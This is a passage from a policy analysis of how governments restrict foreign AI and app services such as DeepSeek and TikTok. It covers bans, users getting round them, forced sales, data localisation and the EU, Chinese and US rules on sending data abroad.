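Access through an API is harder to block than an app or website. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy in April 2023 to comply with the Garante's order. Within days, an Italian developer had opened PizzaGPT, a website that sent visitors' prompts to an OpenAI model through the API, so they needed neither an OpenAI account nor a VPN. A government that blocked DeepSeek's addresses would similarly fail to block a foreign company's product that called DeepSeek from that company's servers.

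### Measured effects of blocking

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measures how Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban affected programmers. It tracks the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days and attributes the gap to the ban. This works only if output in Italy would otherwise have moved in step with the other countries. Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

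Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, to test whether Italians were getting round the ban. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a combination of other countries that matched Italy before the ban. After the ban, interest in circumvention tools rose significantly in Italy relative to the control. They concluded that users adapted quickly but got less work done while doing so.

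Later studies have cast doubt on the 50 per cent figure. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by the same economists, found that less experienced users produced more and better code just after the ban began, but that the effect faded over the next few days. The economists suggest that ChatGPT may have been distracting these users, though that would not explain why the effect differed with experience. *Beyond Code* (2025), another difference-in-differences study of the ban, estimated an immediate productivity loss of 8.7 per cent among Italian users. The studies use different samples and measures, so they do not establish the size of the effect or even its direction. The ban was also too short to show the effects of losing a chatbot for a year.

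The studies' findings on circumvention are more consistent. *Beyond Code* found that searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and then returned to their earlier level. The 2024 study found a jump in circumvention activity within days. Both use population-level data, so they cannot show how many people reached ChatGPT through a VPN or Tor. The 2024 study notes that many employers prohibit these tools on work devices and networks, so people may have used them mainly at home. A block may therefore restrict employees of compliant companies more than private users.

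Circumvention also distorts the productivity estimates. If a third of Italian users had kept access through a VPN and lost no output, an average fall in output of 8.7 per cent would mean a fall of about 13 per cent among the others. The researchers do not know what share of users got through, so they cannot make this correction with any confidence.

The Italian results apply only loosely to DeepSeek. ChatGPT had few close substitutes in 2023, so Italians had good reason to look for a way back to it. Someone who loses the DeepSeek app today can switch to another chatbot or use a DeepSeek model on another company's servers. Blocking DeepSeek would probably disrupt less work than blocking ChatGPT did. It would also give users less reason to use a VPN, so the block would be more effective at keeping people off DeepSeek's own service, though not off its models.

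India's TikTok ban gives clearer evidence about substitution than about circumvention. ShareChat, an Indian social media company, launched a short-video app called Moj within days and said in September 2020 that it had about 80 million monthly users. Instagram brought Reels to India in July, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September. These launches show how quickly competitors moved in, but not how many of TikTok's 200 million users switched to them. It is also unclear how much of the growth came from the ban, because people worldwide were watching more online video during the pandemic. The new apps also benefited from TikTok's complete withdrawal from India.

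For DeepSeek, the evidence after the 2025 restrictions is thinner. AGCM officials could still use the service in Italian that December, so the ban had not closed it, but their access does not show how many Italians were using it. Downloads rose worldwide, but that figure does not separate the countries that restricted the app from those that did not, and download counts do not fall when people delete an app. Measuring the effect of a removal would require daily counts of active users, on both the website and the app, in the country concerned and in similar countries.

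## Keeping data in the country and forcing a sale: the TikTok cases

Blocking a foreign service takes it away from people who may want it, so governments have also tried to keep services running while cutting their ties to the rival state. They can do this through localisation, which keeps users' data inside the country or region, or by forcing the foreign owner to sell. TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, has faced both. Unlike DeepSeek, it had offices and revenue in the United States and Europe.

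Officials worried that China could obtain TikTok users' data and influence what people watched through the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses each person's next video.

### Project Texas and Project Clover

TikTok developed Project Texas while negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The company created a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to control access to American users' data. In June 2022 it began routing all American traffic to servers run by Oracle, a US software company. Under a draft agreement from August 2022, the government would approve the subsidiary's directors and could shut TikTok down in the United States for certain breaches. Oracle would inspect the source code and build the app from it, so that the version in the app stores matched the code it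 had inspected.

In March 2023, TikTok announced Project Clover, which applied the same idea to Europe. TikTok promised to store European data in Ireland and Norway, at a cost of €12 billion over ten years. Staff elsewhere would reach the data through security gateways, and NCC Group, a British security company, would monitor the traffic and audit the controls. TikTok would also pseudonymise some data by replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

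Neither project completely cut off access from China. ByteDance engineers there maintained parts of TikTok's software using real data. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported, based on recordings of internal meetings, that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. That December ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists while trying to find the source of leaks. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that managers had sometimes told staff at the American subsidiary to bypass official channels when sharing data with colleagues outside it.

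American officials rejected the draft agreement, partly because they did not believe they could police it. According to the Justice Department, the source code had 2 billion lines, and Oracle expected a review to take three years. The agreement would also have let some American data keep going to China.

### The Irish decision on remote access

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the EU's lead data protection regulator for TikTok because the company's main European office is in Dublin. It opened an inquiry in September 2021, after TikTok disclosed that staff in China could open European users' data. The data was stored in Singapore and the United States at the time, but the commission treated remote access from China as a transfer to China. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) identifies the resulting decision as the first on data transfers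 to China and the first on transfers through remote access instead of storage.

The EU has no adequacy decision for China, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the European Commission has approved for sending data abroad. It also had to check that Chinese law would not undermine those terms. In its own assessment, TikTok listed Chinese laws that fell short of EU standards, including the National Intelligence Law, but argued that they did not apply to data stored outside China, even when staff in China opened it. The Irish commission found that TikTok had not shown this, and that the Clover measures left the main risk in place because staff in China could still read some data in plain text.

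The Data Protection Commission (2025) announced fines of €530 million against TikTok on 2 May 2025, €485 million for transfers of user data to China and €45 million for a privacy policy that had not named China as a destination. TikTok had six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

The commission also disclosed that TikTok had given it false information. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had said that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025 it told the commission that it had discovered in February that some of this data had been on servers there, and that it had since deleted it. The commission, which learned of the error only because TikTok reported it, opened a new inquiry into the storage in July 2025.

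### Five years of proceedings

TikTok appealed, which under Irish law automatically paused the fines but not the order to stop the transfers. PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal* reports that the order would have cut off data access for thousands of employees in China by late March 2026.

In November 2025 the High Court paused the order too. The judge, Mulcahy (2025), in *[2025] IEHC 619*, accepted that TikTok would probably lose very large sums and could not count on recovering them if it won. Against this he weighed the rights of TikTok's 159 million monthly users in Europe. He judged that a short pause carried little risk for them:

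- the inquiry had taken more than three years, and the commission had never used the GDPR's urgency procedure;
- the commission had found that TikTok failed to prove the data was safe, not that the data was unsafe;
- TikTok had given uncontested evidence that no Chinese authority had ever sought its European users' data.

The pause required TikTok to do what it could to have the appeal heard by March 2026 and to tell users about the commission's decision in plain language, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The commission challenged the pause in the Supreme Court and lost on 30 April 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal* records. The ruling still helps the commission in later cases, because a company must now show a strong case to have a regulator's decision paused before trial, as the law firm Matheson's *Raising the Bar* explains.

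The main hearing opened in March. By then nobody disputed that staff in China could open some European data stored outside China, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld both findings against TikTok. It reasoned that a company relying on contract terms must adequately assess the foreign country's law and be able to prove it has done so, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). The regulator doesn't have to study Chinese law independently, because a gap in the company's own assessment is enough to establish a breach.

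The court found two errors, however. The commission had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted late in the inquiry, and it had concluded, without stating a basis, that the Clover measures did not justify a different order. The court therefore cancelled the order on transfers and sent the question back to the commission. At the end of June, the commission said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to impose new measures (The News International, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*, 2026). Until it decides, TikTok can keep sending European data to China (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, 2026).

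*TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026) dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. According to *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, September 2026), the Data Protection Commission had fined companies about €4.5 billion in total, and they had paid barely €20 million. TikTok can therefore have paid at most a small fraction of its €530 million in fines.

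Because TikTok had a local office, the regulator could fine it, but TikTok could also appeal in court. DeepSeek ignored Italy's order and TikTok spent years contesting Ireland's, and data kept going to China in both cases. The pressure on TikTok still achieved more, since the company rewrote its privacy policy and began building European data centres before it faced any binding order.

### The American divestiture law

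The US Congress decided to change TikTok's ownership instead of supervising its data. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act became law on 24 April 2024. Under the act, the foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The act names ByteDance and TikTok, so it covers any app that ByteDance or its subsidiaries operate. It can also cover other companies that a foreign adversary controls. A company counts as controlled if it has its headquarters in one of the four adversary countries, if people or companies from there own at least 20 per cent of it, or if they direct it. The act applies to such a company only if it runs a large service on which users share content and the president finds that the service is a significant threat to national security.

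The act prohibits app stores from distributing or updating a covered app in the United States, and hosting companies from providing servers for it. It does not make using the app illegal. A company that violates the ban can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who keeps access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was $850 billion.

An app can escape the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that the sale would end a foreign adversary's control of the app and rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The act gave TikTok 270 days to divest, until 19 January 2025. The president could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that binding sale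 agreements were in place.

### TikTok v. Garland

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of video creators argued that the act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the act restricted speech. American courts almost always strike down a law that targets speech because of its content, but the Court held that the government's concern about data collection had nothing to do with the content of TikTok's videos. It therefore applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law survives if it serves an important interest and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

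The Court accepted that stopping China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million Americans was an important interest. It relied on the amount of data TikTok gathered and on Chinese laws that require companies to help the state. TikTok argued that the government could have used disclosure rules, limits on data sharing or the draft agreement instead. The Court held that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive option, and deferred to officials' judgement that they could not rely on the agreement.

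The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate the videos people saw. A lower court accepted this argument in December 2024, but the Supreme Court found that Congress would have passed the act over data collection alone, so it did not rely on the argument. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Justice Neil Gorsuch praised the Court for leaving the manipulation argument aside.

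The data argument applies readily to a chatbot, since people type medical, legal and work problems into it, but the Court warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would "entail a distinct inquiry". It has not said whether the government may restrict a foreign service because of the views it might promote. A law aimed at the slant of a Chinese model's answers would raise that question.

### A year without enforcement

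TikTok shut down its US service on the evening of 18 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Service began to return the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days, and four more orders prolonged the delay until 23 January 2026. None of the five orders used the extension the act allowed. TikTok could not have met the conditions for that extension in January 2025, because no binding sale agreement existed.

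Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores on 13 February 2025, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. That assurance may not protect them permanently, because the government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty and no court has decided whether such letters would bind a later administration. The companies accepted that risk for a year. Congress had passed the act with large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but it could be enforced only through a lawsuit by the Justice Department, which the president had told not to sue.

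### China's export controls and the joint venture

ByteDance also needed permission from China. In August 2020, three weeks after Trump's first order against TikTok, China's commerce and science ministries expanded the list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. The additions included personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which described TikTok's algorithm, and interactive interfaces that use artificial intelligence. Under China's technology-export regulations, a seller needs preliminary approval before substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and then a licence for the signed contract, so Beijing can stop a sale at either stage.

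Beijing used this power as a bargaining tool. In 2023 the commerce ministry said it would firmly oppose a forced sale. In April 2025 a deal was close when Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, and ByteDance told the White House that China would not approve it until it had discussed trade with the United States. The two governments announced a framework for the sale in September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid.

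The deal closed on 22 January 2026 and created TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, Silver Lake (a private equity firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company) each took 15 per cent. Other investors, some of them linked to existing ByteDance shareholders, took 35.1 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the act's 20 per cent threshold. Most of the venture's seven board members are American.

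The joint venture controls American users' data, content moderation and the security of the app. TikTok's global business, which ByteDance still owns, kept its advertising, online shopping and marketing operations in the United States. ByteDance still owns the algorithm. Wang Jingtao, a Chinese internet regulator, said after the Madrid talks that the framework included licensing the algorithm. The joint venture retrains a copy of it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud.

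It is open to dispute whether a licence complies with the act's ban on "any cooperation" over the algorithm. Once the copy is in Oracle's cloud and learning only from American data, ByteDance has no direct way to adjust it. But a licence is a continuing agreement with the former owner, and any updates from ByteDance would look like cooperation. The act leaves the decision to the president, and Trump had already declared in September 2025 that the plan qualified.

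Outsiders would find it hard to challenge that decision in federal court, because they must show that it harmed them, and the companies it affects most directly, such as Apple, Google and Oracle, benefit from it. Oracle also checks the security of a business it partly owns.

### Would the act cover a chatbot?

The act has already affected an AI product, ByteDance's homework helper Gauth, which went offline in the United States along with TikTok in January 2025. If ByteDance offered its chatbot, Doubao, to Americans, the act would apply without any new finding, because it covers everything ByteDance operates. It covers other companies' chatbots only if they meet its general definition, which the table applies to DeepSeek.

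| Condition in the act | DeepSeek's app and website |
|---|---|
| A foreign adversary controls the company | Met, since its headquarters is in Hangzhou |
| Users can open an account to generate, share and view text, images or similar content | Partly met; sharing depends on the app's features |
| More than 1 million monthly active users in at least two of the previous three months | Met; the act does not say that the users must be American |
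| Users can produce content that other users can see, and can see other users' content | Doubtful, since conversations are normally private |
| The president finds a significant threat to national security | Needs a public notice, and a report to Congress at least 30 days before the finding |

Congress wrote the definition for social media, where users post for one another. Chatbot users mostly read the model's answers. If a chatbot lets people publish conversations through a link or talk in a group, the government could argue that users see one another's content. The company could reply that the model wrote most of it, or could remove the feature. A Chinese video generator with a public feed would fit the definition much better.

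The act also works slowly. A company has 270 days to sell after the president's finding. With the 30 days for Congress, the process takes at least 300 days, while a chatbot can become popular within days, as DeepSeek's did.

Even after a finding against DeepSeek, Americans could still use its models in most of the ways they can now. Its website might not need an American host, and the act does not require network operators to block it. American products that call DeepSeek's API or run its published weights would probably fall outside the act, because DeepSeek does not operate them.

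### What a data promise can verify about a hosted model

A foreign AI company could make a promise like Project Clover's and run its model on servers in Europe. An outside overseer could confirm where the servers are, log the connections that leave them and record which employees log in. TikTok's mistake about storage in China suggests the overseer would need direct access to these systems because it could not rely on the company's own account.

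Limiting what staff can read would be harder for a chatbot than for TikTok. A video app's records mostly show that an account watched a certain clip for a certain time, so replacing the account name with a code hides a good deal. A chatbot prompt may itself contain a patient's name or an unpublished contract, so coding the account name does not hide who the prompt is about. The model also normally has to process the prompt in readable form. Engineers who investigate abuse or bad answers will want to read real conversations, and if they work in China, their access counts as a data transfer, as in the Irish case.

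Code review also offers less assurance for AI models. Oracle's reviewers could read TikTok's source code, although there was an enormous amount of it. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, so an overseer has to test the model's answers and repeat the tests whenever the developer replaces the model. The overseer can check that the weights on the server are the ones it tested by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the files.

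Data can also leave through training, because language models can memorise parts of the text they learn from. If a company trained a new version on European conversations and sent the weights to China, some of those conversations could go with them, even if the original records never left Europe. A promise to keep data in Europe would therefore have to cover training and exports of weights as well as stored chats.

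The Irish judgment would make it easier for a regulator to challenge such a promise. The regulator would only have to show a gap in the company's assessment of the risk, not prove that Chinese officials could read anyone's chats. The company's safest response would be to give nobody in China access, which would mean hiring a European team able to run the service alone.

### Selling a company with no local business

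TikTok's American business was worth buying because it had users, advertisers, video creators and employees. DeepSeek has no comparable business in the United States. A buyer would get user accounts, old conversations and perhaps the right to use the name, but not the engineers in Hangzhou. The buyer can already use the published weights for free.

The buyer would also need new models. TikTok's joint venture can keep its algorithm current by retraining it on what Americans watch, but a chatbot falls behind its competitors unless someone regularly builds a better model, which takes expert staff and a great deal of computing power. Getting new models from DeepSeek would create the operational relationship that the act prohibits, and a buyer that could build its own would have had little reason to buy.

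If a Chinese company keeps its weights private, a sale would mean sending them abroad, and Beijing could require an export licence, as it could for TikTok's algorithm. Beijing has less to withhold in DeepSeek's case because the weights are already public. An order to sell DeepSeek's American service would therefore amount to a ban on its app. DeepSeek would have little reason to negotiate, since it would lose far less than ByteDance stood to.

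## Conflicting rules on sending data abroad

The Irish case against TikTok was based on the EU's rules about exporting personal data. China and the United States also restrict data exports, so a company that runs a model in one country for users in another may have to obey several sets of rules. The EU's rules protect the people whose data is exported. China's also give the state control over data it considers important, and the American rules are meant to stop rival governments from getting Americans' data through purchases or contracts.

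| | EU (GDPR, Chapter V) | China | United States (Data Security Program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An organisation sends personal data outside the European Economic Area, or lets someone there read it | An organisation sends personal information or "important data" out of mainland China, or lets someone abroad read it | An American company makes a deal that gives a country of concern, or people and companies tied to it, access to sensitive data |
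| Threshold | None | 100,000 people a year for ordinary personal information; none for sensitive information or important data | From more than 100 people (genomic data) to more than 100,000 (linked identifiers) over 12 months |
| Permitted routes | Adequacy decision; appropriate safeguards plus an assessment of foreign law; narrow exceptions | Government security assessment; standard contract; certification | Security requirements for vendor, employment and investment deals; otherwise a licence |
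| Regulator | National data-protection authorities | Cyberspace Administration of China | Justice Department |
| Maximum penalty | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover | RMB 50 million or 5 per cent of turnover for personal information; RMB 10 million for important data | $377,700 or twice the value of the deal; $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations |

### The EU's test of foreign law

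Personal data can go freely to countries with an adequacy decision, such as Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and, since January 2026, Brazil. For other countries, the exporter needs appropriate safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses, as in TikTok's case.

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schrems II* that standard contractual clauses may not be enough to protect data sent abroad, because they bind the two companies but not the destination country's government. The exporter must therefore assess whether that country's laws and practices would let officials read the data without proper limits. If so, the exporter must add protection, for instance by encrypting the data and keeping the key in Europe. If no measure works, it must not send the data.

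Article 49 of the GDPR contains exceptions to its rules on sending data abroad, including one for people who explicitly consent after learning of the risks. The European Data Protection Board reads these exceptions narrowly, so they are a weak basis for a chatbot that sends millions of conversations abroad every day.

### China's thresholds

Three Chinese laws govern data exports. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to store personal information and important data in China. In 2021, the Data Security Law extended controls on important data to other organisations, and the Personal Information Protection Law set rules for exporting personal information.

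In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China relaxed the export rules. Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) gives an English text. The requirements depend on how many people's information an organisation has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

- ordinary information on fewer than 100,000 people needs no procedure;
- ordinary information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000, needs a standard contract or certification;
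- anything above those limits needs a security assessment by the regulator, which is valid for three years.

Sensitive information includes health, financial and biometric records. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment however many people's data they export. Anyone exporting important data also needs one, but a company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or published a list that includes the data. Some exports are exempt, such as those needed to book a customer's flight abroad or manage staff under lawful employment rules.

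Another exemption lets a company in China receive foreigners' data, process it and send it back without any export procedure, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. DeepSeek can therefore return answers to users in Europe without Chinese approval.

The limits have not changed since 2024, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists them as current. Certification was the last of the three export routes to become fully available, on 1 January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Data Outbound Rules Update* (2025). Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect the same day and raised its maximum fine to RMB 10 million.

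### The American rules on deals

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program stems from an executive order President Joe Biden signed in February 2024. Most of it took effect on 8 April 2025, and the audit duties followed on 6 October. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", which include companies based in those countries, companies at least half-owned by them, their foreign employees and anyone who lives mainly in those countries.

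DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025) sets a "bulk" threshold for each type of data: 100 people for genomic data, 1,000 people for biometric identifiers, 1,000 devices for precise location, 10,000 people for health or financial data, and 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number. The rule applies above these thresholds, even if the company has encrypted the data or removed the names. Under the GDPR, by contrast, companies can send truly anonymous data anywhere.

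It is illegal to sell bulk data to a covered person or to give a covered person access to bulk genomic data. Vendor, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", meaning they are legal only if the American company meets security requirements, keeps records and has an independent audit every year. A contract to use a model through a Chinese company's API would normally be a vendor agreement, because the definition includes cloud computing.

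In one of the rule's examples, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and then licenses it to the parent company. The Justice Department treats this as an illegal sale of data, because the chatbot could reproduce the records if prompted. A hospital that fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights on patient records and licensed the result to a Chinese company could face the same objection.

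The rule does not stop Americans from using the DeepSeek app. Under the rule, a transfer of data counts as a sale only if the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned, and DeepSeek collects prompts from its own users. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which Congress passed in 2024 together with the TikTok law, does not cover the app either. It prohibits data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or entities they control.

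*Data Security Program* (2025), DOJ's official answers to common questions, compares the act with the rule. The act covers more kinds of data, including private messages, photos and videos, but applies only to brokers that sell other companies' data. The rule applies to any American company, including one selling data about its own customers, even if those customers consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act case by case.

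### Foreign demands for evidence

Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires organisations to cooperate when Chinese police or security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Officials must first complete "strict approval formalities". Article 36 prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without Chinese approval. An organisation that refuses a Chinese agency can be fined up to RMB 500,000, but the penalty for giving data to a foreign agency is heavier, with fines of up to RMB 5 million and a suspension of business if the consequences are serious.

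Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains the same ban for personal information (Prighter, *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*). Companies cannot avoid the ban by volunteering the data. Earlier drafts of Article 36 of the Data Security Law applied only when a foreign agency had asked for data, but the final version dropped this condition, according to the law firm Global Law Office (2021). Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* (2021) pointed out that the law did not explain how to get approval or whether the ban covered evidence in civil lawsuits.

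China's Data Security Law can conflict with the GDPR, which lets a data-protection authority demand any personal data and information it needs for an investigation. A developer in Hangzhou needs Beijing's permission to answer fully if Chinese law treats that authority as a law-enforcement body, and the Data Security Law does not settle whether it does. Chinese officials could also have a say when a regulator asks for documents from China, as South Korea's regulator did to check whether prompts held by Volcano Engine had been deleted.

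In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American judges may order a party to produce evidence even if another country's law forbids it, after weighing the interests on both sides. The software company Cadence accused Syntronic of using pirated programs, and in 2022 a federal court in California ordered Syntronic to bring computers from China for inspection, despite its objections under Chinese privacy law. A company under such an order risks a penalty abroad if it complies and in the United States if it refuses.

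The EU's rule is milder. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A European company can still send the data if another part of Chapter V allows it. China widened its defences against foreign extraterritorial measures with a decree in April 2026, reported in Caixin's *China Rolls Out New Rules to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

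### American access to European data

Europeans worry about US access to their data as well as Chinese access. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control when they receive a valid warrant, even if the data is stored abroad, for example in an American company's data centre in Frankfurt. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, but added that this had not happened.

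Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person. The breadth of this surveillance was a main reason the Court of Justice struck down an earlier EU–US data agreement in *Schrems II*.

EU law nevertheless treats the two countries differently. In 2023 the European Commission granted an adequacy decision for American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, after the United States limited surveillance and created a court to hear Europeans' complaints. The French politician Philippe Latombe challenged the decision, and he appealed after the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. Critics doubt that the American court is independent, because it sits inside the Justice Department.

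Legal protections in the two countries still differ. A judge must approve a CLOUD Act warrant, and Microsoft fought a warrant that predated the Act up to the Supreme Court. Companies have no comparable record of publicly contesting Chinese security agencies' demands. But a prompt is readable on the provider's server in either country, so a European who wants to keep it from both governments gains little by moving from DeepSeek's servers to an American cloud. A European-owned host that runs the weights in Europe and has no staff elsewhere would avoid both governments' demands.

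### One model and three senders

Suppose a US hospital wants a Chinese model to summarise health records on 12,000 patients. A person in Germany uploads their own medical file to the same model. A German medical-device company's subsidiary in Shanghai wants it to summarise health records on 12,000 Chinese patients. Each of them can use the developer's servers in China or run the published weights locally.

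| Sender | Model hosted in China | Same weights hosted locally |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Restricted, and in practice banned for identifiable records | Lawful under the US programme |
| German user | Lawful for the user; unlawful for the provider, on the Berlin commissioner's view | Lawful, with no transfer if the host and its staff are in the EU |
| Shanghai subsidiary | Lawful, since nothing leaves China | Lawful in China; needs a security assessment if the server is in Germany |

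The hospital's 12,000 records exceed the limit of 10,000 for health data, and the developer is a covered person, so the contract is a restricted vendor agreement. The rule includes a very similar example, in which a medical facility hires a Chinese company for IT services. The hospital must meet the *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which require it to prevent covered persons from accessing data that is "linkable, identifiable, unencrypted, or decryptable" with common technology. A model normally has to read the records in plain text, so the hospital cannot meet that standard if it sends identifiable records to a server in China. It could try removing every detail that might link a record to a patient, but that is difficult with doctors' free-text notes.

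Genetic test results in the records can change the outcome. If 1 per cent of the patients have them on file, that is 120 people, above the limit of 100 for genomic data, and the transfer is prohibited whatever security measures are in place. Sending the records in small batches does not avoid the rule, because the limits apply to the total sent to the same company over 12 months. A hospital sending records on 900 new patients a month would reach 9,900 after eleven months and cross the limit for health records in the twelfth. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still applies to transfers below the limits.

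If the hospital runs the weights on its own machines, no covered person gets access and the programme does not apply, even if a Chinese company trained the model. If an outside company hosts the model, the programme may apply, depending on the host's legal status and who can open the records. A Chinese company's American subsidiary normally counts as an American company, but its American branch counts as foreign. If the subsidiary lets engineers in China open the records, its agreements with those engineers are restricted.

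The German user breaks no law by uploading the file, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities. It is less clear whether the provider does. The Berlin commissioner found that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China, and the transfer rules have no minimum number of records. However, under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, no transfer takes place when people give their data directly to a foreign company, because there is no exporter. Italy's Garante relied on the GDPR's security duty, which avoids this problem. A German doctor who uploads a patient's file is clearly an exporter and needs appropriate safeguards even for a single record.

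If the model's weights are on a server in Frankfurt, Chapter V of the GDPR does not apply unless someone outside Europe can read the data, as TikTok's staff in China could.

The Shanghai subsidiary, by contrast, exports no data when it uses the model in China, although Chinese law still requires a legal basis for handling health information, normally the patients' consent. If the parent company runs the weights in Germany and the subsidiary sends its records there, the subsidiary exports sensitive information on more than 10,000 people and needs a government security assessment. With 8,000 patients, a standard contract or certification would be enough. China's count restarts every 1 January, unlike the American 12-month total, so in principle the subsidiary could send 8,000 patients' records in December and another 8,000 in January without an assessment.

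Once the records are in Germany, the GDPR applies to the parent's work on them, and returning the summaries to Shanghai counts as a transfer to China. The EU's standard clauses require an assessment of Chinese law for this transfer only if the German company has mixed in data it collected in Europe. China has a similar exemption for foreign data that companies process there and return.

### Can standard clauses make transfers to China lawful?

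Privacy campaigners say standard contractual clauses usually cannot protect Europeans' data in China. In January 2025 the Austrian group noyb filed complaints against six Chinese services, including TikTok, Temu and WeChat, arguing that Chinese law gives the state too much access for any contract to be enough. The clauses require the recipient to tell the exporter about government demands for data and to challenge unlawful ones. A Chinese company may be unable to do either, because the National Intelligence Law requires it to assist intelligence work and Article 48 of the Data Security Law punishes companies that refuse official requests for data. European users also have no independent court in China where they could complain about intelligence agencies.

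Exporters reply that the GDPR contains no blacklist of countries. The Data Protection Board's recommendations let them consider whether a problematic law affects their particular data in practice, if they have objective evidence for their conclusion. A factory that sends a purchasing manager's name to a Chinese supplier is taking a very different risk from a hospital that sends diagnoses. The Irish decision leaves room for this argument, because it was based on TikTok's failure to prove adequate protection. But TikTok's assessment still failed despite its evidence that no Chinese authority had sought its European data, which suggests that a company's own history of government requests carries limited weight.

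The exporters have the better reading of the law, but it probably does not help a chatbot hosted in China. Contract clauses can work for data of little interest to the state, or for coded data when the key stays in Europe. But the board could not think of a technical measure that would protect data when a cloud provider needs to read it in plain text in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. Inference on a server in China fits that description. Prompts can also contain almost anything, so the developer cannot show in advance that they will be of little interest to the state.

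The Commission wrote the current clauses for recipients that are not subject to the GDPR, but DeepSeek is subject to it under Article 3(2). In 2024 the Commission announced plans for separate clauses for recipients that are subject to the GDPR. These would give such companies a suitable contract but would not change Chinese law.

### Enforcement in the United States and changes in Europe

The Justice Department has done little with its programme. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, writes that it has "largely remained inert" since the department published guidance in April 2025, and that companies are still waiting for licences and advisory opinions. As of August 2026 the department had brought no civil enforcement action. The administration requested no money for the programme in its 2027 budget, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata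 helped to run the programme and wants Congress to fund it, so the account is not neutral. But the newest document listed on the department's programme page, DOJ's *Data Security*, dates from September 2025, which is consistent with Licata's description.

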